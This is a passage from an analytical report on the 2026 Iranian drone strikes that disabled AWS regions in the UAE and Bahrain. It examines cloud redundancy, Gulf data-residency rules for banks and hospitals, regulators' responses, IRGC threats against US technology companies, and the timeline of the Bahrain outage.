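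Christian nevertheless wrote that "standard cloud redundancy models failed" and called the event a wake-up call about relying on one region. He attributed the failure to simultaneous strikes, but the two UAE zones went down about sixteen hours apart, and overlapping outages were enough to cause it. According to an article by the software news site InfoQ, summarized in Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*, nobody had tested the model in a conflict zone before.

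Tareq Tahboub of the software company Engagesoft told EnterpriseAM that running in several regions was "no longer optional". That is too strict for a small business that can tolerate a few days offline, because a second live region is expensive. Such a business still needs a recent backup outside its main region, which costs far less.

Customers could not have solved the problem by spending more inside the UAE. They could have rented enough servers to run their whole service from any one zone, but AWS sold no version of regional S3 that could survive the loss of two zones. Spare servers in mec1-az1 would have been little use to an application that needed S3 or DynamoDB. Customers who wanted more protection had to leave the region, or at least keep copies outside it.

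AWS's case is weaker for the night of 1 March, when only one zone was down. At 9:41 p.m., the company wrote that customers running redundantly across zones "are not impacted by this event". Yet it had already reported errors in the networking functions, and for hours afterwards customers struggled to move addresses to healthy zones. Bahrain had similar control-plane errors after losing a single zone. AWS could point to its long-standing advice to keep spare servers running and avoid control-plane changes during a failure, but that evening it advised customers to launch replacements in the other zones, which required a working control plane.

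## Amazon's advice to move data abroad and the Gulf's data-residency rules

On the evening of 1 March, AWS was still recommending that customers rebuild in the UAE's other two zones. By the next morning it was telling them to move important data out of the region, The Stack reported. In Bahrain, which had lost only one zone, AWS recommended restoring systems either in a working zone or in another region, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Increased connectivity issues and API error rates* (2026). After confirming the drone strikes, AWS "strongly" recommended that customers anywhere in the Middle East migrate at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*.

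According to ThaiCERT's summary, AWS suggested regions in the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific, depending on each customer's regulatory requirements. Customers had to find out what their regulators would accept. Amazon repeated the request to migrate on 23 March, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon's Middle East Cloud Operations* (2026), and added that many Bahrain customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Most UAE customers eventually migrated too, according to a later AWS notice copied by StatusGator.

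Some customers had legal reasons to hesitate before moving their data. Christian wrote that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers "couldn't legally move their data" abroad and had to wait for repairs. This overstates the rule for banks, which can keep copies abroad with permission, but it is more accurate for hospitals. A contract can impose the same limit where no law does. A software company that has promised to keep a client's files in the UAE needs the client's agreement before copying them to Frankfurt.

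### The central bank's rule for UAE banks

The Central Bank of the UAE requires the country's banks to keep their "Master System of Record" in the UAE at all times. This record includes all the data a bank needs for its core activities, such as serving customers, managing risk and meeting its legal duties. The rule has applied since 31 May 2021 and appears in *Outsourcing Outside the UAE* (2021), Article 6 of the central bank's outsourcing regulation for banks.

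Article 6 does not forbid a second copy abroad. If that copy includes confidential customer data, the bank needs the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that someone might gain access to the data through foreign legal proceedings. The destination country must protect the data as well as the UAE would, and its secrecy laws must not block UAE supervisors' access to it.

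With approval, branches of foreign banks may instead keep their main record abroad and a copy in the UAE that they update at least once a day. In March this was the safer arrangement, because a foreign branch that lost its UAE copy still had its main record at head office. A local bank that did only what the basic rule required could lose its only record.

Article 6 of the regulation mentions political upheaval and poor infrastructure as risks of using a provider outside the UAE. The Central Bank of the UAE's accompanying *Outsourcing Standards for Banks* (2021) come closer to the problem of March 2026. They warn banks against relying on one provider for many activities and require recovery plans that include a way to bring outsourced work back in-house or switch to another provider.

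Banks also need the central bank's formal "non-objection" before they sign a contract to outsource an important activity. The application includes a risk assessment, a summary of the checks on the provider, the agreement of the bank's audit and compliance staff, and proof of board approval. The standards set no deadline for the central bank's reply and no faster process for emergencies.

It was also unclear what counted as consent. In *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE*, Simmons & Simmons asked what form would be sufficient and how the central bank would manage approvals. A bank can obtain consent years before it needs it if a clause in the account-opening terms is enough, but a bank with a million customers can't collect separate signed forms during an outage if those are required.

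### Health, personal and government data

Health data falls under a stricter law, Federal Law No. 2 of 2019 on information technology in health care. Article 13 bans storing, processing or transferring data abroad if it concerns health services provided in the UAE. Health authorities can make exceptions in coordination with the health ministry. A 2021 ministerial decision lists these exceptions, which cover particular purposes such as treatment abroad, laboratory tests, research and insurance claims. A standing backup of all of a hospital's records does not obviously fit any of them.

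A hospital that breaks the ban risks a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000). But the same law requires it to keep each patient's records for at least 25 years after the last procedure, which it cannot do if it obeys the ban and loses its only copy.

The UAE's general data-protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, is overseen by the UAE Data Office and does not require companies to keep data in the country. They may send personal data to countries with adequate protection, and to others under a suitable contract or with the person's explicit consent. The law does not cover government data, health and banking data that have their own legislation, or companies in free zones with their own data-protection laws. Its looser terms were therefore of little use to the customers who faced the most difficulty in moving data abroad.

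Government bodies follow separate security rules, which vary with the emirate and the sensitivity of the data. In Dubai, for example, cloud companies must meet a local security standard before serving government and semi-government bodies, as Stark and Wilkie (2026) note in *Sovereign 2.0*. A ministry can still get permission to move its data abroad more easily than a bank can, because the state both controls the data and grants the permission.

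Bahrain's Law No. 30 of 2018 resembles the UAE's general law. Companies may send personal data to any country whose data protection the authorities consider adequate, and a 2022 order lists more than 80 such countries. To send data elsewhere, a company needs the person's consent, another ground such as carrying out a contract, or permission from the Personal Data Protection Authority. Banks must also get approval from the Central Bank of Bahrain before outsourcing important functions, so what a bank may keep abroad depends largely on the terms of its approval.

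### A bank and a hospital on 2 March

Suppose a UAE bank and a UAE hospital each kept every copy of their data in ME-CENTRAL-1. Their best chance to make another copy was the night of 1 March, when two zones still worked. After about 9:00 a.m. on 2 March, S3 was failing and they could read only some of their data. The table shows what each could lawfully do with the data it could still reach.

| Data | UAE bank | UAE hospital |
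|---|---|---|
| Programs and settings without personal data | May go abroad | May go abroad |
| Staff records | May go abroad under the general data-protection law | May go abroad under the general data-protection law |
| Customer or patient records | May go abroad with central bank approval and each customer's written consent, but a full record must stay in the UAE | May go abroad only under a listed exception or a new decision by the health authorities |
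| Copies with another provider inside the UAE | Allowed, with a non-objection if the new contract covers an important activity | Allowed under the residency rule |

The bank could immediately send its programs to Frankfurt and set up servers there, but it could not lawfully add customer accounts without consent. If it did not already have that consent, it would have had to collect a signed form from every customer, including some who could not open its app. Even with every permission, the copy in Frankfurt would not have met the bank's duty to keep a full record in the UAE, so it also needed working equipment there, either its own or another provider's.

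The hospital could send the file of a patient about to have surgery in London, since treatment abroad is one of the exceptions. That exception did not cover the whole database, and even consent from every patient would probably not have been enough to send it. Doctors might have found some of the missing results in the health-information exchanges that hospitals share, such as Malaffi in Abu Dhabi, but these do not replace a hospital's own records.

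For both, the quickest lawful option was to copy the records to machines elsewhere in the UAE. This would have protected the records against the loss of the second AWS zone the next morning, though not against a wider attack. Article 6 contains no emergency exception, so a bank manager who saved the accounts by sending them to Frankfurt that night without permission would have broken the rule.

### What regulators did after the strikes

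The UAE central bank kept the rule but soon applied it less strictly. It sent banks short-term no-objection certificates that let them move some data abroad, according to The Banker, cited in Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (10 March 2026). Bank executives told Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was reviewing requests for recovery sites abroad case by case. Some banks had asked to use such sites as a precaution, even though the strikes had not affected their systems.

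The central bank did not name preferred countries. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, citing Reuters, reports that companies leaving the Gulf favored India and Singapore. India has the advantage of being close, since Mumbai is less than half as far from Dubai as Frankfurt is.

No published text of the certificates or of a general waiver is known, so it is unclear how long the permissions lasted, which data they covered and, most importantly, whether banks still needed each customer's consent. The central bank's public statements were about other things. Its governor, Khaled Balama, said on 5 March that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide" (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*), though ADCB's app had still been down about a day earlier. The central bank also announced an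 emergency package to keep banks supplied with cash. Among other measures, it let them draw on up to 30% of their required reserves (Salaam Gateway, *UAE central bank eases liquidity rules to support banks amid regional tensions*).

By 10 March, Semafor had found no similar easing elsewhere in the Gulf. No published waiver for UAE health data or for Bahrain's banks is known from the following months. Bahrain needed a waiver less for ordinary personal data because its law already allowed transfers to many countries.

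The UAE central bank was still enforcing data residency soon after the emergency permissions were granted. In April, it told financial institutions to stop serving customers through messaging apps, partly because the apps might process or store customer information abroad, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE banks banned from seeking documents via WhatsApp*.

The UAE central bank then kept the residency rule in a new regulation on operational risk, which it sent to financial institutions on 24 July. The regulation again requires a Master System of Record in the UAE, even when a firm outsources the work, with special provisions for foreign branches, according to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026). The 2021 outsourcing rule covered banks. Rasheed's *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the new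 regulation covers all licensed financial institutions and took effect on 14 September.

The regulation also requires firms to show that critical operations can continue through "severe but plausible scenarios". Pinsent Masons' *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules* suggested that the war may have prompted the greater attention to resilience. After March, a bank would struggle to argue that losing a whole cloud region was implausible. It now has to prepare for that loss while keeping its full record in the UAE. It also still needs a non-objection before outsourcing anything that could materially affect critical operations. In practice, it will need a second provider in the country, an approved copy abroad, or both.

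Data rules across the Gulf showed little sign of a general loosening by the autumn. On 31 October, Gulf Times' *Data residency rules reshape payment technology in Qatar and the Gulf* (2026) described them as getting tighter.

### Encrypted copies, data embassies and other remedies

One proposal is to keep encrypted copies abroad and the keys in the UAE. A bank would encrypt its records before they leave the country, so the foreign data center's operator could not read them. This works well for backup but less well for failover, because a server in Frankfurt needs access to the key to show customers their balances. The keys also become a new point of failure, since the copy abroad is useless if a drone destroys the building that holds the only set. Encryption does not settle the legal question either, because Article 6 has no exception for encrypted data.

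A data embassy is a data center in one country where another country's data has legal protection similar to that of an embassy. Estonia made the best-known data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of important state records there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian premises without permission.

Gulf governments had mostly used the idea of data embassies to attract foreign data. A 2018 Bahraini decree lets data that foreign customers store in Bahrain remain under their home country's law, and Saudi Arabia published a similar draft law in 2025. To protect their own data against war, Gulf states would need data embassies outside the region. Each one requires an agreement with a host government, which takes time and depends on the two countries staying on good terms. Estonia's agreement protects state data, and a Gulf state would have to decide whether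 its own should also cover private banks and hospitals.

*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by late October Oracle was offering "digital embassies" as it expanded in both countries. Only the host state can grant a digital embassy legal immunity, though a company can supply the building and servers.

A second provider inside the country avoids most of these legal problems. Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud* describes a "sovereign financial cloud" that the UAE central bank has launched for licensed institutions with Core42, a cloud company owned by G42. A bank with a current copy there could have recovered its data in March even if AWS lost everything, as long as Core42's own sites stayed up. But the same drones can reach both providers' buildings, and putting many banks on one national system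 would create another concentrated target.

Gulf states could instead agree to treat data stored in any of them as if it were stored domestically. Semafor noted that international banks often complain about having to duplicate data storage across the region, so an agreement would save them money even in peacetime. It would do less to protect data from Iran, because the other Gulf states are within reach of the same missiles and drones.

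### Control-plane sovereignty

Stark and Wilkie, of the University of Technology Sydney and the consulting firm Accenture, use the strikes on AWS to argue that rules about where data is kept are not enough. They call the older approach, which focuses mainly on location, Sovereign 1.0. Under their Sovereign 2.0, a country or organization also needs control over who can run a service, hold its encryption keys, inspect its logs and order its recovery. They use "control plane" more broadly than AWS does, to include the authority to make these decisions as well as the software that carries them out.

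Their point about recovery is most relevant to the UAE. They argue that existing standards rarely settle who may order a failover across a border in a crisis. They want organizations to authorize such moves in advance, name the people in charge and rehearse the plan. For the bank in the example, the central bank would approve a site in Frankfurt in peacetime, and customers would consent when they opened accounts. A duty manager could then have ordered the switch on the evening of 1 March without waiting for further approval. The UAE central bank had the power to approve a move, but most banks apparently had to request approval after the attack.

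Stark and Wilkie acknowledge that their model is a design proposal that nobody has yet tested in real systems. They expect it to add cost and complexity, and think it could slow repairs if foreign engineers have to wait for local approval, so they would reserve the strictest controls for the most sensitive services.

They also want organizations to be able to operate and recover their services without outside intervention. That is hard to do when renting from AWS, since only AWS's engineers could repair S3 and DynamoDB in March. Keeping control at home is also risky in wartime, because the people and the key-storage equipment may be in the same city as the damaged data center. A bank could keep a second set of keys and a few authorized staff abroad, but it would give up some of the local control that the model is meant to secure.

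## Iran's statements naming American technology companies as targets, March and April 2026

Iran's warnings before the war covered American "facilities" and "assets" but named no company. Iran began threatening specific companies after the AWS strikes. In the first week of March, an Iranian news agency gave a military reason for the strikes. By 3 April, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that answers to the supreme leader, had threatened eighteen companies by name, claimed an attack on Amazon in Bahrain and threatened Stargate UAE.

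### The Fars post and the Tasnim list

Fars News Agency, which has close ties to the IRGC, said on Telegram that the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centers" in the work of the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services, according to the machine translation in TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported this as a claim about the Bahrain site, but the post also covered the UAE sites. Fars described two direct hits in the UAE and serious damage in Bahrain. Amazon had announced much the same on 3 March, so these details are not evidence that Fars had inside knowledge. RUSI attributes the explanation to the IRGC itself, speaking to state media.

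On 11 March, Tasnim, another news agency with ties to the IRGC, published a list of what it called Iran's "new targets in the region". It posted the list on X and described the sites as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to Euronews (2026). In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 29 sites on the list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to AWS and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle.

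Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) treats the list as confirmation that data infrastructure had become a deliberate target. But several of the sites were not data centers. The Tel Aviv sites that Tasnim listed included the main offices of Palantir, which makes software for the US military, along with Amazon and Microsoft offices and an Nvidia engineering center.

The Saudi newspaper Okaz described the threat as Iran's response to an American and Israeli strike on a bank in Tehran the day before. This was probably the strike on a data center linked to Bank Sepah, which CSIS dates to 11 March, the day of the threat. The site held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army, and its loss disrupted their pay. The strike may explain why Tasnim published a list of technology sites that day, but it cannot explain the AWS strikes, which came more than a week earlier.

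### The IRGC's threat to eighteen companies

The IRGC itself issued the threat of 31 March. Capacity (2026) traced it to Sepah News, the IRGC's official outlet, and the Russian news agency TASS traced it to the IRGC press office. Telegram channels then spread it, which is probably why *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), an Anadolu article reprinted by The Express Tribune, credits only "IRGC-affiliated" channels.

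bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* gives all eighteen names:

- the technology companies Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and Spire Solution;
- the Emirati AI company G42;
- Boeing, GE, JP Morgan and Tesla.

The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It said an attack earlier that day had killed a number of Iranians. According to Quartz, the IRGC also blamed the companies for their alleged role in the killings of Khamenei and its commander, Mohammad Pakpour.

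The threat was to take effect at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. The IRGC said it would target one of the companies' facilities for every further assassination. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces immediately and urged everyone living within a kilometer of the companies' sites, in every country of the region, to evacuate. In a city like Dubai, the area within a kilometer of an office can contain thousands of homes. Iran's English-language broadcaster Press TV carried the same warning, which Pakistan's Such TV reprinted in *IRGC warns it will target US tech companies for abetting terror*.

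### The claim of 2 April about Bahrain

Amazon was not among the eighteen companies named, but the next site the IRGC claimed to have hit was Amazon's. On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

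The IRGC claimed the attack the next day in a statement carried by state media. It said its forces had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's data center in Bahrain, as one of seven sites linked to the United States and Israel, in retaliation for assassinations. It threatened to punish the companies it had already named "much more severely" if the assassinations continued. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* notes that the IRGC also said, without offering evidence, that Amazon was preparing to leave the region.

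The ministry's report and the Financial Times' source support the claim that the site was hit, but neither described it as destroyed. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*.

### The video about Stargate UAE

On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC threatened retaliation if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants. DataCenterNews quoted him promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump had also threatened Iran's desalination plants.

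The video identified Stargate UAE with pictures, though that passage does not mention it. It showed Google Maps zooming in on what looked like an empty patch of desert in Abu Dhabi, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". It then switched to a night-vision view of the campus, still under construction. TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center* notes that the video also showed the heads of partner companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), this was the first time the IRGC had singled out the site.

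The IRGC had presented its 31 March threat as punishment for what the companies had already done. The Stargate threat was a deterrent, to be carried out only if the United States bombed Iran's power plants. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) had observed two days earlier that data centers "can be held hostage". A ceasefire took effect less than a week after the video, and there is no known attack on Stargate UAE.

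### Other sites and the companies' responses

An Oracle data center in Dubai may also have been damaged. Particle News' *IRGC Threatens Abu Dhabi Stargate AI Hub Linked to U.S. Tech Firms* reports that debris hit it on 2 April. The claim is disputed, and Particle News only compiles other outlets' reports, so this is weak evidence that the site was hit, and weaker evidence that Iran aimed at it.

The companies said little publicly. Amazon declined to comment on Fars's claim that its data centers supported the US military, and later declined to discuss the 1 April strike. Confirming such work would have helped Iran justify its attacks. Denying it might have reassured other customers, but would have required Amazon to discuss what data a client stored and where, which cloud companies avoid. Intel said it had activated measures to protect its employees and facilities in the region, according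 to Quartz.

Soliman (2026) found in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that most of the large American technology companies were still silent about their plans for the Gulf in late May. Some were waiting to see how the war ended. People in the industry told him that projects could speed up again once the outlook was clearer, which is hard to reconcile with the IRGC's claim that Amazon was leaving.

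### What the US military runs on AWS

The US military uses AWS. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. RUSI adds that AWS has had long-term contracts with the Israeli military and hosts the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for choosing targets.

Maven, which Palantir builds, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. An officer can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

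Maven also includes Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. In 2024, Palantir announced that it would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies in a secret-level computing environment supported by AWS. CSIS found that Claude had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions up to then. Anthropic said in 2025 that national security agencies were using a special version, Claude Gov, on AWS infrastructure.

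It is less clear how much Claude contributed to the targeting of Iran. Kahn cites news reports that the military used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that does not recommend targets. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage predate large language models, and Claude mainly makes them easier to operate. But an unnamed official cited by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. Both accounts can be right, because a tool that does not choose targets can still help its users process many more of them.

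The IRGC's accusation of 31 March therefore had some basis, at least for Palantir. But its list of companies does not closely match the accusation. The list left out Anthropic and Amazon, and included Tesla and JP Morgan, which have no known part in Maven.

### Whether military work ran in the Gulf

None of this shows that the buildings in the UAE and Bahrain did military work. The Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS, make it unlikely that they held American government data. Under the contract clause *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a contractor must keep such data in the United States or its outlying areas, unless it is on the military's own premises. The official responsible for the system's security must approve any exception, and the contracting officer must then notify the contractor in writing, according to DFARS's *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying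 areas*. Secret work has further restrictions, and AWS runs separate regions for it that ordinary customers cannot use, whereas the UAE and Bahrain regions were open to banks and delivery apps.

The Pentagon may have approved an exception to the rules without announcing it. The clause does not cover a contractor's own business records, so a company that supplied an American base could have kept its accounts or schedules in Bahrain. It also does not bind the armed forces of the Gulf states. Israel's military could have used the AWS regions in the Gulf too, but it had less reason to because AWS has a region in Israel.

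No published evidence shows that any of the three damaged data centers housed a military system. Kahn reported on 9 March that it was not known whether the strikes had affected American military computing.

Iran probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used these sites. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that it did, since cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's data is. Fars's explanation also suggests this, if the translation is accurate, because Iran would not need to "identify" a role it already knew about. An attacker could in theory find out by disabling a data center and watching which military systems fail, but a military customer could move its work to another region, and Iran would have needed a close view of American operations to notice any disruption.

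### Accident or deliberate attack

The UAE strikes were probably deliberate. RUSI rates this as highly likely, because Iran had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. By Amazon's account, drones directly struck two of its buildings, and the zones that failed went down about sixteen hours apart, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both hits were accidents. One could still have been. SynMax's satellite images showed a damaged AWS roof in the Khalifa Industrial Zone, and *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (ACLED, 2026) lists the Khalifa Economic Zones among Iran's targets, so a drone meant for a neighboring site might have struck Amazon's building.

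Even if the attack was deliberate, Iran's leaders may not have decided on it. RUSI notes that Iranian units may have been acting on their own initiative, so a junior commander may have chosen the targets.

Iran could more plausibly have damaged the Bahrain data center by accident in March and claimed the strike afterward. The strike landed near the data center, and Iran was attacking many other sites in the country. Fars could have added Bahrain to its explanation after Amazon announced the damage. This explanation does not apply to the strike of 1 April, which came the day after a public threat against American technology companies and which the IRGC claimed within about a day.

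### Military effect, economic pressure and signaling

Analysts differ on what Iran hoped to gain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that the Gulf states had sided with the United States over China in building their AI infrastructure, and that Washington then made the data centers dual-use, serving its military as well as civilians. RUSI accepts that disrupting military computing can be a sensible aim but thinks Iran had little reason to be confident that these strikes would achieve it. It gives more weight to the harm to Gulf governments and American companies, and to the effect on ordinary people who suddenly could not pay or bank as usual.

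Soliman thinks Iran wanted to make investors doubt that the Gulf was safe enough for large AI projects. The wider pattern of attacks supports an economic motive. ACLED, which collects data on conflicts, counted 172 attacks by Iran and allied Iraqi groups on non-military sites in the six Gulf monarchies between 28 February and 30 July. Of these, 48% hit energy facilities, 27% hit airports and ports, and 19% hit other commercial sites, including factories, financial centers, high-rises and data centers. Most of these sites have little to do with military computing, but damage to any of them hurts a Gulf economy. However, attacks on non-military sites made up only about 18% of Iran's land attacks on these countries, and the rest hit military or unspecified targets.

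Economic pressure on the Gulf does not fully explain why Iran chose Amazon. RUSI points out that Iran could have alarmed investors by hitting any foreign company's data center, including one owned by Alibaba or another Chinese company. An American target had the added advantage of threatening companies that drive the US stock market, and with it President Trump's economic agenda. The later threats are consistent with this, since neither Tasnim nor the IRGC named a Chinese company. They are weaker evidence of Iran's intent on 1 March, because Iran may have seen the value of threatening technology companies only after the first strikes drew so much attention.

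The UAE's experience after the ceasefire is better evidence that Iran was trying to put pressure on governments. The UAE restored flights and trade with Iran while keeping its relations with the United States and Israel. ACLED recorded 47 attacks on non-military sites in the UAE up to 8 April, two over the following ten weeks, and none between the US–Iranian memorandum of 17 June and the end of July. In that last period Iran carried out 17 such attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain, which had remained hostile to it. The American data centers were still in the UAE, so Iran would still have had a reason to attack them if it had mainly wanted to destroy military computing. However, ACLED does not count attacks on data centers separately, and they are probably a small share of the total.

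## Bahrain goes offline, late March to June 2026

For three weeks after the drone strike of 2 March, the Bahrain region ran on two of its three zones. A second zone began to fail on 23 March, and by 2 April customers could no longer use the region. AWS first acknowledged the outage on its public dashboard on 30 April, when it also warned that repairs in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months.

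### Three weeks on two zones

On 3 March, AWS urged customers to copy their S3 files and other critical data out of Bahrain, and linked to a script for doing so. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces the notice. Customers in Bahrain had much longer to act on the advice than those in the UAE, where the second zone failed about sixteen hours after the first. AWS later wrote that most customers in Bahrain had left before the region went down.

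Kong, a software company, had moved in the opposite direction, rebuilding its Middle East service in Bahrain after it failed in the UAE on 2 March. That evening, important AWS services in Bahrain were not responding either, but by the next morning almost everything worked. On 5 March, Kong found that some of its web addresses still pointed to the failed UAE region, so customers using one of its tools had been getting errors.

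Errors in Kong's service in Bahrain rose on 23 March, and on 2 April the company announced an "indefinite outage". It advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

### The disruption of 23 March

Amazon confirmed the new disruption only after Reuters asked about it. A spokesperson blamed drone activity in the area, according to *Amazon Says AWS's Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity* (Bensinger, 2026). The next day, AWS's status page still showed 3 March as its last update, as w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted. AWS had moved its detailed updates to customers' private dashboards by then, so the affected companies may have known more than the public did.

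Amazon did not say that a drone had hit its data center, and it gave AFP no location or description of any damage for *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Its statement is consistent with a direct hit, a nearby strike or a power cut.

Alkira, which connects companies' cloud networks, noticed problems from 4:07 p.m. Bahrain time, in a different zone from the one it had lost at the start of the month (*Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026). ScientiaMobile, an image-delivery company, wrote in *Middle East Region* (2026) that the conflict had affected "both" zones in Bahrain, and moved its traffic elsewhere. The region has three zones, so the company presumably meant the two it used.

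These logs conflict with AWS's account, published in September, which dates the disruption of the second zone to April. On 25 March, MongoDB was still repeating AWS's count of one impaired zone in Bahrain, though it had used the same wording for weeks and may not have checked. The next day it warned that customers could not modify their databases there and that some databases might not work normally. The second zone probably failed in part on 23 March and completely in April, and AWS seems to have dated the disruption from the complete failure. The zone may instead have recovered before a later strike disabled it again.

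### The strike of 1 April

The Bahraini interior ministry's post about the 1 April fire, quoted by Virgin Radio Dubai (2026), gave no location or details of the damage. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Financial Times, whose source linked the attack to AWS, placed the strike at the headquarters of Batelco. Batelco is the country's main telecom company and manages AWS systems there. It is unclear whether the building housed one of the three zones or other equipment, such as network connections.

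By about 7 p.m. that day, MongoDB was describing its customers' systems in Bahrain as "not operational". Customers could not move them to another region or restore them from backups held in Bahrain. Early on 2 April, Elastic, a search-software company, took Bahrain off its list of available regions and reported in *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026) that existing systems there were inaccessible. Kong posted its notice that evening.

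Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that when the IRGC claimed the attack on 2 April, it described the attack as its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms. The IRGC was therefore apparently not claiming the disruption of 23 March. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reported that the IRGC also said it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai.

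| Date | Event in Bahrain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A drone strike nearby disables one zone | Amazon's statement |
| 23 March | A second zone begins to fail | Customers' logs; Amazon confirms only a disruption caused by drone activity |
| 1 April | An Iranian attack sets a company's building on fire | Interior ministry; one unnamed source links it to AWS |
| 1–2 April | Customers lose the use of the region | Logs of MongoDB, Elastic and Kong |
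| 2 April | The IRGC says it has "destroyed" Amazon's center | Iranian claim; nobody else has confirmed destruction |
| 30 April | AWS publicly describes the region as unavailable | AWS's dashboard |

Bahrain fared worse than the UAE, although AWS described two disrupted zones in each. Some customers' systems in the UAE kept running, mostly in mec1-az1, but nothing in Bahrain remained usable. AWS has not explained the difference. If the strike did hit Batelco's headquarters, it may have cut network connections that the third zone also needed. The third zone may also have been damaged, since AWS later wrote only that the damage had spread over "multiple" zones.

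### Amazon's internal message

On 3 April, the technology newsletter Big Technology published parts of an internal Amazon message in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The message described zones in Bahrain and the UAE as "hard down", and Amazon expected them to be "unavailable for an extended period". Other zones were "impaired but functioning". Amazon had no timeline for a return to normal in either region.

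The message also told Amazon's teams to shrink their own services to "the minimal footprint required to support customer migration". AWS products such as databases and monitoring tools run on servers in the same data centers as customers' programs. Customers can use the servers a team gives up to start their systems, copy the data out and leave. This leaves AWS's services with fewer spare servers, and the message warned staff not to expect normal levels of redundancy.

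Kantrowitz summed this up as an instruction to "deprioritize" the two regions. The passages he quoted are about how to share out the remaining servers, not about repairs, so they don't show that Amazon had stopped trying to fix the regions. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told CNBC in early April that teams were working around the clock to keep equipment online and help customers move, according to Particle News.

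The article seems to mean that each region had one zone hard down and one impaired. This matches the two zones AWS had already named in the UAE. It also supports customers' reports of trouble in a second Bahrain zone, but is harder to reconcile with MongoDB's report that nothing in the Bahrain region worked. Amazon may have written the undated message before the 1 April strike, or the second zone may still have had power and working servers that were of little use without S3 and DynamoDB.

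Amazon did not dispute the message when Kantrowitz asked about it. A spokesperson referred him to the company's public statement on the disruption.

### The update of 30 April

AWS's public dashboard had not changed for eight weeks when the company posted a notice for each region on 30 April. The two notices gave different advice:

| | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| State of the region | Unable to "reliably support customer applications", though some still ran normally | "Currently unavailable" |
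| Advice | Move everything accessible to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups as soon as possible | Restore from remote backups in other regions |
| Time to normal operations | Several months | Several months |

Customers in the UAE could still recover some of their data, but those in Bahrain could not move any, so AWS's advice helped only the Bahrain customers who already had a copy elsewhere. MongoDB had been telling its customers since 1 April that there were "no recovery options" for data held only in Bahrain. AWS also confirmed that it had suspended billing in both regions.

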